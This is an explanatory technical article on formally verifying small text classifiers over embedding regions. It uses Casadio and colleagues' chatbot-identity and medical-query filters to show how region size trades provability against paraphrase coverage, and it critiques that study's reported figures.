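# How large to make an embedding region: provability against coverage of paraphrases in language-model verification

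## Embedding regions and what a certificate over one says

Formally verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that it gives an acceptable answer on every input in a defined set, whereas testing checks only the inputs someone tried. Researchers developed the method largely on image classifiers and began applying it to text in about 2019. A text classifier sorts sentences into a fixed list of classes, and a property worth proving is that it puts every rewording of a sentence in the same class as the original.

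Nobody can list every rewording of a sentence, so researchers represent sentences as vectors (lists of numbers) and prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every vector in a chosen region. This is called an embedding region, and the proof is a certificate for it. A larger region contains more rewordings, but it is harder to certify and may also include sentences with different meanings.

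### From a sentence to a class

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to admit to being a machine whenever a user asks. The law may require this. Gros, Li and Yu point out in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021) that a 2018 California law forbids bots to mislead people about their artificial identity to make a sale or sway a vote. Users ask the question in many ways, such as "Are you a robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?". In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) propose placing a small classifier in front of the chatbot as a filter. When the filter recognises the question, a tightly controlled rule-based system answers instead of the chatbot.

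The filter works on numbers, so a sentence encoder, E, first converts the sentence to a vector. E is a large trained model that maps a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" to a vector of fixed length, called the sentence's embedding. It is trained to give sentences of similar meaning nearby vectors, but does so only approximately. The small classifier, N, then computes a score for each class from the vector and outputs the class with the higher score, so the class of a sentence s is N(E(s)).

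A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, works on N alone. *ANTONIO* by Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, explains that encoders are too large to verify. The base version of BERT, a common language encoder, has about 110 million trainable parameters, while the best verifier of the time could handle networks of a few hundred thousand nodes. The encoder matters to the certificate only because it determines which vector represents each sentence. If the company replaces the encoder, the old proof still holds for the old vectors, but the same sentences now map to different ones.

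### What the verifier proves

With images, a region around an input makes immediate sense. A greyscale picture is a list of brightness values, and anyone who nudges each value slightly still has a picture. A proof over a small ball around a photograph therefore covers infinitely many images that nobody has seen. (A ball that is too large causes trouble even here, since it includes distortions that no longer resemble the photograph.)

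Sentences have no such in-between cases. "Are you a robot?" and the typing error "Are you a ronot?" have separate embeddings, and the points on the line between them generally don't correspond to any text. Because the set of all finite strings of characters is countable, their embeddings have zero total volume, so almost every point in a region corresponds to no text. Casadio and colleagues concluded in the ANTONIO paper that balls small enough to verify were very unlikely to contain any unseen sentence, and called the resulting guarantee "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless".

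No known procedure lists the sentences whose embeddings lie inside a given region. The encoder only maps sentences to vectors, and most vectors don't correspond to any sentence. An engineer can, however, propose a sentence, encode it, and check whether its vector falls inside the region. So the classifier's behaviour on the vectors in a region can be proved, but finding out which sentences those vectors represent requires testing.

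For a region S with intended class c, the verifier proves exactly this:

for every vector z in S, N(z) = c.

The certificate applies to a new paraphrase p of "Are you a robot?" only if E(p) lies in S, which the verifier has not shown. The certificate also does not depend on what a sentence means. If the encoder places "Are you a doctor?" inside S, the proof guarantees that the filter will misclassify it. Casadio and colleagues call it seemingly paradoxical that the same region can pass formal verification and fail an empirical check.

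The harm this does depends on what the filter is used for. A chatbot that needlessly announces that it is a machine is a nuisance. But if an engineer certifies a region of supposedly safe requests, a dangerous request that falls in that region is certified as safe too.

The certificate is useful because it covers sentences before anyone writes them. Once a user has typed a sentence, the company can run the filter and see its answer without the certificate. This is why it matters how many unwritten sentences a region contains.

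### Two ways to draw a region, and four ways to score it

An ε-cube around a sentence's embedding x contains every vector z with |zⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for all coordinates j. Constructing it requires no knowledge of language beyond that sentence.

A paraphrase box is built from a sentence and its perturbations, which are machine-made variants ranging from typing errors to full rewordings. The engineer embeds them all, finds the smallest value aⱼ and the largest value bⱼ in each coordinate j, and includes every point z with aⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ bⱼ. The box's width can differ between coordinates. Casadio and colleagues call this box a "semantic subspace". In one example, they use "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and six word-level variants, which gives a box around seven embeddings.

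An invented example with two-number embeddings shows how the measures work. Let the filter answer "asks about identity" whenever the two numbers add up to less than 10, and draw three regions:

- Region A is an ε-cube with ε = 0.5 around "Are you a robot?" at (2, 2). Both coordinates run from 1.5 to 2.5.
- Region B is a paraphrase box around "Am I speaking with a person?" at (5, 2) and two perturbations at (6, 2.4) and (5.6, 3.5). It runs from 5 to 6 and from 2 to 3.5.
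- Region C is a paraphrase box around "Aren't you a chatbot?" at (2, 5) and two perturbations at (2.6, 7) and (4, 5.8). It runs from 2 to 4 and from 5 to 7.

The sum is largest at a region's upper right corner, so checking that corner settles the whole region. The sum there is 5 for A, 9.5 for B and 11 for C, so A and B pass and C fails. The three sentences used to build region C all have sums below 10, and the filter classifies each of them correctly. The proof fails at the corner (4, 7), where there is no sentence.

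Now take ten test sentences, five of which ask about identity.

| Test sentence | Asks about identity? | Embedding | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you a robt? | yes | (2.2, 1.9) | A |
| Am I texting a real human? | yes | (5.4, 2.6) | B |
| Are you a human or a bot? | yes | (3.0, 6.0) | C |
| Am I talking to a machine? | yes | (2.5, 6.5) | C |
| r u an machine | yes | (1.0, 3.5) | none |
| Are you a doctor? | no | (5.2, 3.0) | B |
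| Do you like robots? | no | (7.0, 4.0) | none |
| Are you a mother? | no | (8.0, 5.0) | none |
| Do you know about robotics? | no | (9.0, 3.0) | none |
| What is your favourite food? | no | (9.0, 8.0) | none |

Four measures follow.

- Verification rate = regions proved ÷ all regions = 2/3, or 67%. The literature's word is "verifiability".
- Coverage = test paraphrases inside at least one region ÷ all test paraphrases = 4/5, or 80%. The literature calls it "generalisability".
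- Certified coverage = test paraphrases inside at least one proved region ÷ all test paraphrases = 2/5, or 40%.
- Embedding error = regions that contain at least one known intruder ÷ all regions = 1/3, or 33%. An intruder is a sentence of another class whose embedding falls inside a region, here "Are you a doctor?" in B.

Half of the coverage in this example comes from region C, about which the verifier proved nothing. Readers of "67% proved, 80% covered" could easily mistake the second figure for a guarantee. *NLP Verification* by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), the preprint of the 2025 study, similarly lists 50.91% coverage for a single huge box whose verification rate was zero.

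Coverage also differs from accuracy. "r u an machine" lies outside every region, so it has no certificate, but its numbers add up to 4.5 and the filter classifies it correctly.

Embedding error needs the most caution of the four. It counts regions that contain any other-class sentence, so B would score the same with fifty such sentences as with one, and thousands of clean regions can keep the score low despite a few bad ones. Counting only the proved regions, A and B, would raise the score from a third to a half. A score of zero means only that none of the other-class sentences tested fell inside a region. Casadio and colleagues also measure the share of other-class sentences that fall in any region, which is one in five here.

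### The two datasets

Most of the measurements use two collections of short English texts. One of them, R-U-A-Robot, contains 6,800 utterances, only some of which ask whether the speaker is a machine. Gros and colleagues labelled 2,720 as positive, meaning that a reply confirming non-human identity would clearly fit, 680 as ambiguous, and 3,400 as negative. They included many hard negatives, such as "do you like robots?" and "are you a doctor?", so that a classifier could not succeed by spotting a word or an opening phrase.

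Small differences in wording can change an utterance's label, and the labels are partly a matter of convention. "Are you a nice person?" counts as positive, "are you a nice robot?" as ambiguous, and "are you a mother?" as negative. Casadio and colleagues merged the ambiguous utterances into the positive class because they considered an unnecessary disclosure better than a missing one. Each class then has 3,400 utterances.

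All the original positives come from a grammar, a set of rewriting rules that combines openings such as "am i talking to a" with endings such as "chatbot" or "real person". The full version has over 150 rules and can produce more than 100,000 distinct strings. Gros and colleagues widened it using suggestions from 34 people, then tested it on 370 new utterances from 31 crowdworkers. The grammar recognised only 47.6% of the positives, though the survey had encouraged the crowdworkers to be inventive.

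The medical set comes from *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI* (Abercrombie and Rieser, 2022). It has 2,917 queries: 1,417 post titles from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions, and 1,500 from randomly selected parts of Reddit. One nurse practitioner graded the data by seriousness, and crowdworkers labelled a subset. Serious and critical cases were so scarce that Casadio and colleagues merged all medical queries into one positive class, so the verification work makes little use of the grades. Abercrombie and Rieser warn that forum titles differ from what people type to a chatbot, and they do not claim that a system trained on them would do well in the real world.

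The robot questions in one positive class are many wordings of nearly the same question, while the medical queries in the other have little in common beyond their field. A rate measured on one set may therefore not hold for the other.

### The benchmark classifier and its 30 inputs

The baseline network of Casadio and colleagues takes 30 numbers as input and has two fully connected layers, of 128 and 2 units. Counting one bias per unit, it has 4,226 adjustable values, far fewer than any modern encoder. They report test accuracy of 93.57% on the robot set and 94.49% on the medical set. Boxes and networks from this line of work are also used in VNN-COMP, an annual contest between verifiers, under the name safeNLP. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) presents safeNLP as the first benchmark of its kind, and *The 7th International Verification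 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still lists it with the same task, which is to prove that the network assigns every point of a 30-dimensional box to the positive class.

The version of Sentence-BERT built into the ANTONIO tool produces embeddings of 384 numbers. Casadio and colleagues rotate the embedded data so that boxes fit it more closely, then use principal component analysis to keep only the 30 directions in which the data vary most. Having fewer inputs makes training and verification faster and reduces the verifier's over-approximation. The published volumes confirm that 30 dimensions remain. An ε-cube with ε = 0.05 has sides of 0.1, and its listed volume is 10⁻³⁰, or 0.1³⁰.

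A box in 30 dimensions does not limit the 354 directions that the analysis discarded. Two sentences that differ only in those directions become the same point in the classifier's input, so no choice of ε can separate them. A new sentence must go through the same rotation and reduction as the original data before it can be checked against a region.

The study's tables list 3,400 regions for the robot set and 989 for the medical set, but the robot count needs correcting. The robot set's cubes with ε = 0.05 have a stated total volume of 2.89 × 10⁻²⁷, and each cube has a volume of 10⁻³⁰, so there are 2,890 cubes. That is exactly 85% of 3,400, the share that Gros and colleagues assigned to training and validation together. So 3,400 is probably the size of the whole positive class, including the test questions, and 2,890 the number of regions.

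## What happens to proof and coverage as a region grows

Suppose an engineer enlarges a region S into a region T that contains all of S. Any proof that the classifier N gives class c at every vector in T also holds for S, because every vector in S is in T. If N misclassifies a vector in S, no proof exists for either region, because T contains that vector too.

When region T contains region S, every paraphrase whose embedding lies in S also has its embedding in T, so enlarging a region can add paraphrases but never removes any. The same is true of intruders. Coverage and embedding error can therefore only rise or stay level as a region grows, and once a proof fails for one region, it also fails for every larger region that contains it.

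### One cube at four sizes

The earlier example used an invented cube around "Are you a robot?" at (2, 2) and a filter that answers "asks about identity" whenever the two numbers add up to less than 10. The sum is largest at the cube's upper right corner, where it is 4 + 2ε, so the filter gives that answer throughout the cube as long as ε is below 3. The ten test sentences are then distributed as follows.

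| ε | Same answer throughout? | Test paraphrases inside | Intruders inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| 3.3 | no | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| 4.5 | no | 5 of 5 | 1 |

When ε increases from 2 to 3.3, the proof fails and the cube takes in "Are you a doctor?" but no new paraphrases. At ε = 4.5, the cube contains all five paraphrases, but none of them is certified. Certified coverage is 20% at ε = 0.5, 40% from ε = 1.5 up to 3, and zero from 3 onward.

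Every embedding x has a breaking point like this one, written ε*(x). It is the distance from x to the nearest vector that N puts in a class other than the correct class for x, where distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate. A perfect verifier would prove every cube around x with ε below ε*(x) and no cube with ε above it. If cubes of the same size are drawn around many sentences, such a verifier's verification rate is the share of sentences whose breaking point exceeds that size. When N misclassifies the original sentence, ε*(x) is zero and no cube around it can be verified.

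Intruders can also make the proof fail. If N classifies an intruder correctly, it gives that vector a different class from the one the proof requires throughout the region. Any intruders in a proved region must therefore be ones that N misclassifies. So with an accurate classifier, a region that grows to include intruders usually stops being provable.

All of this depends on one region containing the other, as with two cubes that have the same centre. A cube and a box fitted to a sentence's perturbations often overlap without either containing the other. The box can then hold more paraphrases than the cube and still be easier to prove.

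### Two reasons a proof fails

A proof always fails when the region contains a misclassified vector. It can also fail when the region contains none, if the verifier's estimate of the classifier's output is too loose to rule one out. A network with a single input is enough to show both failures.

Let the margin m(x) be the score of the intended class minus the score of the other class, so that the classifier is right wherever m(x) is positive. Let ReLU(x), the standard building block of these networks, equal x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x), and the network combines them as

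m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) + 0.9·ReLU(x), for x between −ε and ε.

The two terms nearly cancel, which leaves m(x) = 1 − 0.1·ReLU(x). Its lowest value on the region is 1 − 0.1ε, at x = ε. The margin is therefore positive across the whole region when ε is below 10. When ε is above 10, the region contains real misclassified points, so no verifier could prove it.

Interval bounds, the verification method that needs the least compute, find the range of each hidden unit separately and then take the worst combination. Here each unit lies between 0 and ε, and the worst combination sets the first to ε and the second to 0. This gives the margin a lower bound of 1 − ε, which is positive only for ε below 1. At ε = 5 the bound is −4, although the true minimum is 0.5. No input produces −4 because the two units are always equal, a constraint that interval bounds ignore.

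Linear relaxation keeps part of it. This method encloses each ReLU between two straight lines in x. On this region ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + ε)/2, and it never falls below αx for any slope α from 0 to 1. Substituting the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second gives

m(x) ≥ 1 − (x + ε)/2 + 0.9αx.

With α = 5/9 the terms in x cancel and the bound becomes 1 − ε/2, so the method proves the region for every ε below 2. This limit is twice that of the interval method, but the range from 2 to 10 remains unproved. Slides on verification from ANITI (2024), an AI research institute in Toulouse, describe linear and convex relaxations as outer approximations that only imply robustness. A positive bound therefore proves that a region is robust, but a region with a negative bound may still be robust.

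A verifier can recover the exact answer by splitting the problem at zero. For x ≤ 0, both units equal 0 and the margin is 1. For x ≥ 0, both equal x and the margin is 1 − 0.1x. The network is linear in each half, so the verifier finds the true minimum and proves the region up to 10. Verifiers that can always settle the question this way, given enough time, are called complete. But the number of cases can double with each unit that may switch on or off within the region. The baseline classifier has 128 such units, so the worst case is 2¹²⁸ cases.

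Small regions are easier to verify because they are less likely to contain a misclassified vector and because fewer units cross zero within them. A unit that stays on one side of zero throughout the region is linear there, so a verifier that tracks linear expressions loses no precision on it.

The verification rate is the same whether a region goes unproved because the verifier's bounds are too loose or because the region contains a misclassified point. An engineer who sees a low rate should find out which is the cause, since a better verifier can fix loose bounds, but a misclassified point requires a smaller region or a different classifier.

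### How Casadio and colleagues varied the size

In their main experiment on region size, Casadio and colleagues varied the regions and kept the classifier fixed, using the baseline network without the robust training that can raise verification rates. They drew regions only around training sentences of the positive class, reasoning that the negative class means "everything else" and has no common meaning to enclose. The verifier was ERAN, which computes linear bounds of the kind above and is not complete.

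The regions came in three designs:

- ε-cubes around each positive sentence, with ε = 0.005 or ε = 0.05.
- Boxes around clusters. The k-means algorithm, which groups nearby points, divided the positive embeddings into 50, 100, 200 or 250 clusters, and each cluster got the smallest box that holds it.
- One box around the whole positive class, cut back until it contained no known negative sentence.

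To measure coverage, they generated new strings from the same positive sentences. A program inserted, deleted, replaced, swapped or repeated characters. It also deleted, repeated or reordered words, changed the tense or number of verbs, or added a negation. For the medical set, they added rewordings from Polyjuice, a language model trained to produce variants of a sentence. This gave 144,500 robot perturbations and 11,209 medical ones. These strings are unseen only in a weak sense, because they derive from the sentences at the centres of the cubes.

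The test-set totals don't quite match the paper's description. Casadio and colleagues write that they applied each type of perturbation four times to each sentence, and that both test sets are about two orders of magnitude larger than the originals. The robot total is exactly 50 times 2,890, which supports 2,890 as the true number of robot cubes. The medical total is only about 11 per sentence, but four applications of each type would give more than 40. The medical coverage figures are therefore based on a much smaller test set than the paper describes.

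### What the sweep found

The table shows the results and one derived quantity, "Side", which is the side of a cube with the same volume as the average region in that row. This makes boxes and cubes easier to compare. A dash means that Casadio and colleagues give no figure.

| Regions | Robot: side | Robot: proved | Robot: coverage | Medical: side | Medical: proved | Medical: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
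| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 0.01 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 0.01 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 0.10 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| 250 clusters | 0.20 | 0.41% | – | 0.22 | 4.08% | – |
| 200 clusters | 0.22 | 0.52% | – | 0.24 | 2.10% | – |
| 100 clusters | 0.27 | 1.33% | – | 0.28 | 0.00% | – |
| 50 clusters | 0.29 | 0.00% | – | 0.34 | 0.00% | – |
| One box for the class | 0.46 | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.52 | 0.00% | 37.13% |

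The smallest cubes are nearly all provable but contain few perturbations. On the medical set, ERAN proved about 968 of the 989 cubes, but all 989 together contained only ten of the 11,209 perturbations. The robot cubes contained 2,821 perturbations in total, or about one per cube. The robot questions are close variants of one another, so some perturbations may have landed in a neighbouring question's cube, which still counts towards coverage. Casadio and colleagues did not test this explanation.

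Some of the failures at this size may come from the classifier's own errors rather than from bounds or distance, because a cube around a misclassified sentence cannot pass at any size. The baseline misclassifies about 6% of the robot training sentences, counting both classes, which could account for a good part of the 11.33% of robot cubes on which ERAN failed. Misclassification could also account for all the medical failures, which came to only 2.14%.

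At ε = 0.05, coverage rises to 38.47% for the robot data and 28.49% for the medical data, but ERAN proves none of the robot cubes and one in twenty of the medical ones. The coverage is also less impressive than it looks, because the robot perturbations are only typing errors and small edits to words. A perturbation lies in a cube only if it is within ε of the centre in all 30 coordinates, and more than three in five of the robot perturbations differ from every original sentence by over 0.05 in at least one coordinate.

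The running text of Casadio and colleagues' paper makes the results look better than the tables do. It says that cubes of ε = 0.05 have "up to 48%" coverage "at the expense of only up to 5% of verifiability", but the table gives 38.47% coverage. The 48% is probably a rounding of the 47.67% reported for boxes built from word-level perturbations. The second phrase could suggest that the larger cubes lowered the verification rate by five percentage points, when the rate fell to 5% or less. The text also gives a rate of up to 99.60% for the smallest cubes, but that figure is for a classifier trained on those cubes. The baseline's best rate is 97.86%. These problems appear in both the preprint and the journal version, so the tables are the safer source.

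Casadio and colleagues report no cube sizes between ε = 0.005 and ε = 0.05, although the robot verification rate drops from 88.67% to zero over that interval. At ε = 0.02, for example, we can infer from the nesting of the cubes only that coverage lies between 1.95% and 38.47%. An engineer looking for the best ε would have to test sizes within this interval.

### Which cause of failure was at work

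Casadio and colleagues rechecked the ε = 0.05 cubes on the same baseline classifier with Marabou, a complete verifier. Marabou proved 1.79% of the robot cubes and 37.96% of the medical ones. About a third of all the medical cubes had therefore failed under ERAN only because its bounds were too loose, even though the classifier gave a single answer throughout each of those cubes.

A complete verifier, however, proved fewer than one in fifty of the robot cubes that had previously failed. Most of the rest probably contain misclassified points, although a complete verifier can also run out of time. The difference between the datasets fits how they were built. The robot set includes many hard negatives, so the class boundary is likely to pass close to many of the positive sentences.

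Coverage and verification rate set limits on certified coverage, but they don't give its value. On the robot set with ERAN, certified coverage is at most 1.95% for the small cubes and exactly zero for the larger cubes and the whole-class box. On the medical set, it is at most 0.09% for the small cubes. For the larger medical cubes, if perturbations were spread evenly over the cubes, it would be about 1.4% with ERAN and 11% with Marabou. These two figures are rough guesses, because provable cubes may contain more or fewer perturbations than the others.

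### Clusters and the whole-class box

Clustering was meant to produce boxes large enough to hold many sentences but small enough to leave out other classes, and it hardly helped. The robot rates of 1.33%, 0.52% and 0.41% each correspond to roughly one proved box, so they don't establish a trend. The medical rates rise more steadily, to about ten proved boxes out of 250. K-means can produce clusters with very few members, whose boxes are tiny, and these may be the ones that were proved. If so, the average box size is a poor guide to the size of the provable boxes.

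The whole-class box was unlikely to be verified, and Casadio and colleagues expected a rate near zero. They started with the smallest box around all positive training sentences. Whenever it contained a negative sentence, they moved one face inward until it just passed that sentence's embedding, choosing the face that would exclude the fewest positive sentences. They warn in a footnote that perturbations of a removed sentence may remain inside. If the classifier correctly labels any of these as negative, no verifier can prove that the whole box is classified as positive.

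The problem is worse than the footnote suggests, because the new face is only e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, away from the removed sentence. The classifier is a continuous function, so its scores hardly change over such a distance. If it correctly classifies the last negative sentence that the procedure removed, it also assigns the negative class to a neighbouring vector just inside the new face. That vector belongs to the box, so the proof must fail.

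Since the classifier labels most training sentences correctly, the zero in the table is almost entirely a result of how the box was cut. That result is weak evidence about large boxes that stay farther from known negatives. The same problem can affect the clusters, because Casadio and colleagues combined clustering with this procedure.

Even this box, the largest in the experiment, misses 49% of the robot perturbations and 63% of the medical ones. The cuts must explain part of this, since moving a face to exclude a negative sentence may exclude positive ones too. Before the cuts, the box contained every positive training sentence by construction, but Casadio and colleagues don't report how many perturbations it contained then. The low maximum coverage therefore applies to boxes that contain no known negative sentences. An engineer willing to accept negative sentences could enlarge a box until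 it covered every perturbation, but could then prove nothing useful about it.

### Why volume misleads

Casadio and colleagues attribute the fall in verification rate to the "low verifiability of the high-volume subspaces". But in 30 dimensions, volume greatly exaggerates differences in size. A cube with side w has volume w³⁰, so making it ten times wider, from ε = 0.005 to ε = 0.05, multiplies its volume by 10³⁰. The same widening raised coverage about 20-fold on the robot set and about 320-fold on the medical set.

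The difficulty of a proof depends much more directly on width. If the margin were a linear function with weights w₁ to w₃₀, its lowest value on a cube around x would be

m(x) − ε(|w₁| + … + |w₃₀|).

Making the cube ten times wider multiplies its volume by 10³⁰ but makes the possible drop in the margin only ten times larger. The drop also depends on the number of dimensions, because it is a sum over coordinates and a corner of the cube can move against the classifier in all 30 at once. At ε = 0.05, the straight-line distance from the centre to a corner is about 0.27, which is √30, or about 5.5, times the distance to the nearest face.

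Volume can't explain one case in the sweep. On the robot set, the average box for 250 clusters has about 640 million times the volume of an ε = 0.05 cube, yet ERAN proved about one of the boxes and none of the cubes. On the medical set, the average box has 24 billion times the volume of the cube, and ERAN proved 4.08% of the boxes and 5.00% of the cubes. A cube extends equally far in every direction, including directions in which the sentences of a class barely differ. The classifier may be sensitive to changes in those directions, where a box drawn around actual sentences stays narrow.

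Comparing volumes can also make modest coverage look remarkable. Casadio and colleagues call their coverage encouraging because the regions fill so little of the box that encloses the whole dataset. For the robot cubes with ε = 0.05, the share is 4.71 × 10⁻²³ (they label it a percentage, but it is the plain ratio of the two volumes). The box has the same volume as a cube with a side of about 0.72. Each small cube is roughly a seventh as wide, so in 30 dimensions it has only about (1/7)³⁰ of the box's volume. Nearly all of the box contains no sentences, so the fraction of it that the regions fill is not a sensible standard for how many paraphrases they should contain.

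## Choosing the paraphrases a region must hold

The necessary size of a region depends on which paraphrases an engineer wants it to contain. A narrow region may be enough for typing errors, but full rewordings tend to lie farther from the original. Some rewordings also turn out not to be paraphrases. The engineer therefore has to choose a source of paraphrases before setting ε or drawing a box.

### Four sources of paraphrases

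Character edits are easy to produce and change the text only slightly. The program that Casadio and colleagues used never changes the first or last letter of a word and skips words of one or two letters, so it can turn "robot" into "rboot" but can't produce text-speak such as "r u an machine".

Whether a word edit is safe depends on the class. Adding a negation does no harm in "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?", which is still a question about identity. In the medical set, a negation turns "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee", and it is unclear whether that is still a medical query. Casadio and colleagues write that they left negation out of the medical perturbations for this reason, although a footnote to their coverage experiment still lists negation.

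Language models can rewrite a whole sentence. Polyjuice, a counterfactual generator based on the older model GPT-2, makes controlled changes to a sentence that need not preserve its meaning. For later experiments, Casadio and colleagues replaced Polyjuice with Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot from 2023, which they prompted with "Rephrase this sentence 5 times".

A deployed filter will meet human rewordings, but Casadio and colleagues left out human-written attacks because too little data existed. *Perturb Your Data* (2025), a study that uses paraphrases to mark training data, cites an average of 0.78 for human paraphrases on P-SP, a score of similarity in meaning. Its own model-written paraphrases scored above 0.88 on all but one dataset. The comparison is rough because the human and model paraphrases come from different texts, but it suggests that a box built around model rewordings may be too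 small for human ones.

The table below compares the machine-made variants. It gives the share of each kind whose cosine similarity to the original sentence is above 0.6, measured with the Sentence-BERT encoder. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. A smaller share means that kind of edit tends to move a sentence farther. The last two columns give the percentage of variants that each of two annotators judged to keep the class.

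| Variants | Robot: above 0.6 | Medical: above 0.6 | Robot: same class | Medical: same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 87.8% | 96.1% | 88% and 85%, with word edits | 90% and 98%, with word edits |
| Word edits | 99.2% | 99.6% | see above | see above |
| Vicuna rewordings | 67.0% | 92.1% | 78% and 70% | 88% and 74% |

Typing errors move the embedding more than word edits do, probably because a typing error can make the one word that matters ("robot") unrecognisable, whereas repeating or moving a word leaves every word intact. Rewordings move it most. Judging by their average volumes, the medical boxes around Polyjuice rewordings are about 20% wider in each coordinate than those around character edits.

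### How one invalid paraphrase stretches a box

A paraphrase box extends to its outermost points, so one sentence that doesn't belong can make it much larger, no matter how many good paraphrases are close together.

The invented filter from earlier has a limit of 10 on the sum of an embedding's two numbers. An engineer builds a box from "Are you a robot?" at (2, 2) and three valid variants: "Are you a ronot?" at (2.3, 1.8), "Are you robot a?" at (1.9, 2.4) and "Would you be a robot?" at (3.1, 2.7). If a language model also generates "Have you ever met a robot?", which doesn't ask about identity, the result depends on where the encoder puts this sentence.

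| Box | First number | Second number | Largest sum | Proved? | Test paraphrases inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid variants only | 1.9 to 3.1 | 1.8 to 2.7 | 5.8 | yes | 1 of 5 |
| With the bad rewording at (2.4, 7.2) | 1.9 to 3.1 | 1.8 to 7.2 | 10.3 | no | 3 of 5 |
| With the bad rewording at (6, 2.2) | 1.9 to 6 | 1.8 to 2.7 | 8.7 | yes | 2 of 5 |

The bad rewording, at (2.4, 7.2), makes the box six times larger, and the proof fails. As with region C, it fails because of an empty corner, here (3.1, 7.2), since even the bad rewording has a sum of only 9.6. Coverage still rises from 20% to 60%, so an engineer who looked only at coverage would prefer the larger box.

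At (6, 2.2), the proof succeeds, which is arguably worse than a failed proof because the certificate guarantees that the filter will treat "Have you ever met a robot?" as a question about its identity.

An invalid paraphrase has many more chances to enlarge a real box. In their later experiments, Casadio and colleagues built each box from a sentence and up to 16 variants: five character edits, six word edits and five Vicuna rewordings. A box in 30 dimensions has 60 faces, so each of the 17 sentences fixes between three and four of them on average. Almost any invalid sentence in the set will therefore push at least one face outward.

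### What two annotators made of the perturbations

Casadio and colleagues gave two annotators 290 pairs of original and perturbed sentences, 160 from the robot set and 130 from the medical set, to find out how often perturbations change the class. The pairs included ten examples of each type of character and word edit, and 50 Vicuna rewordings from each dataset. The annotators rated grammar and similarity of meaning, and judged whether the positive label was still correct or answered "unsure". None of the pairs came from Polyjuice, so the check gives no evidence about the boxes built from its rewordings.

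Vicuna's rewordings were nearly always grammatical but preserved meaning less reliably. The annotators judged that 78% and 70% of the robot rewordings kept their label, and 88% and 74% of the medical ones. Each figure is based on only 50 sentences, so a result of 78% is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 87%.

The annotators rejected the label outright for 20% and 24% of the robot rewordings, but for only 4% and 0% of the medical ones, where most of the remaining answers were "unsure". The medical class includes any question about health, and a distorted medical question is usually still medical. Questions about whether one is talking to a machine form a much narrower class, so a small change can move a sentence out of it.

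In one robot example from the paper, Vicuna turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about identity. A medical example, "Where did my period go??", became "I seem to have misplaced my period", as if the user had lost an object. High similarity in meaning doesn't guarantee that a paraphrase stays in the class either. Both annotators gave high similarity scores to a rewording that changed "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" to "does that make it a machine or a person", yet both said that it no longer belonged to the class. The rewording asks about computers in general instead of the listener.

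The annotators also disagreed about which sentences were faulty. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 when ratings are unrelated, was 0.29 for labels (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.39). The coding may have lowered it, because Casadio and colleagues coded "yes" as 1, "no" as 2 and "unsure" as 3, which makes a "yes" against an "unsure" count as a bigger disagreement than a "yes" against a "no". The measure also tends to be low when nearly all answers are the same. Even so, the counts allow for substantial disagreement. One annotator accepted 39 of the 50 robot rewordings and the other accepted 35, so both could have accepted as few as 24 of the same rewordings or as many as 35.

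These error rates matter more for boxes than for single sentences, because one bad rewording is enough to spoil a box. If a fifth of rewordings change the class and the errors are independent, 67% of boxes with five rewordings contain at least one error (1 − 0.8⁵). At the other annotator's rate of 24%, the share is 75%. The true share is probably lower, since errors are likely to cluster on sentences that are hard to reword, but it's unlikely to be small.

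### Filtering by cosine similarity

Reading tens of thousands of perturbations is impractical, so Casadio and colleagues tried an automatic filter. It embeds the original sentence and the perturbation, and keeps the perturbation only if their cosine similarity is above 0.6 (an angle of less than about 53 degrees). They then rebuilt the boxes from the remaining sentences.

This shrinks the volume of the boxes by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold reduction, for example, would shorten the average side by about a fifth. Certified coverage rose slightly in the only comparison for each dataset.

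The threshold is still loose. For embeddings of length 1, a similarity of 0.6 means a distance of 0.89, whereas the corner of a cube with ε = 0.05 is only 0.27 from its centre. Reducing the embeddings to 30 dimensions can shorten the distance between them, but many accepted rewordings probably still lie far outside the cube.

A more serious problem is that the filter is circular, because it selects paraphrases with the same encoder that determines where sentences lie relative to a region. It keeps sentences of another class that the encoder wrongly places near the original, and it discards valid paraphrases that the encoder places far away, along with the evidence that the region misses them. Filtering the test set the same way would therefore raise measured coverage without making the region more useful.

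Which paraphrases the filter keeps depends on the encoder. Casadio and colleagues ran the filter with three encoders. Of the same 12,223 Vicuna rewordings of robot questions, Sentence-BERT keeps 67%, while a GPT-based encoder with 2.7 billion parameters keeps 82%. The difference of 1,834 sentences comes from the encoders, since the meaning of the sentences is the same in both cases. Sentence-BERT also rejects 12% of the character edits to robot questions, while the larger encoder rejects 2%, so many of the rejections probably result from poor handling of misspellings.

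The 67% is close to the 70% and 78% that the annotators accepted, but the filter and the annotators may have rejected different sentences. Casadio and colleagues don't report how the filter treated the 100 Vicuna rewordings that people had already labelled, which would have tested this directly.

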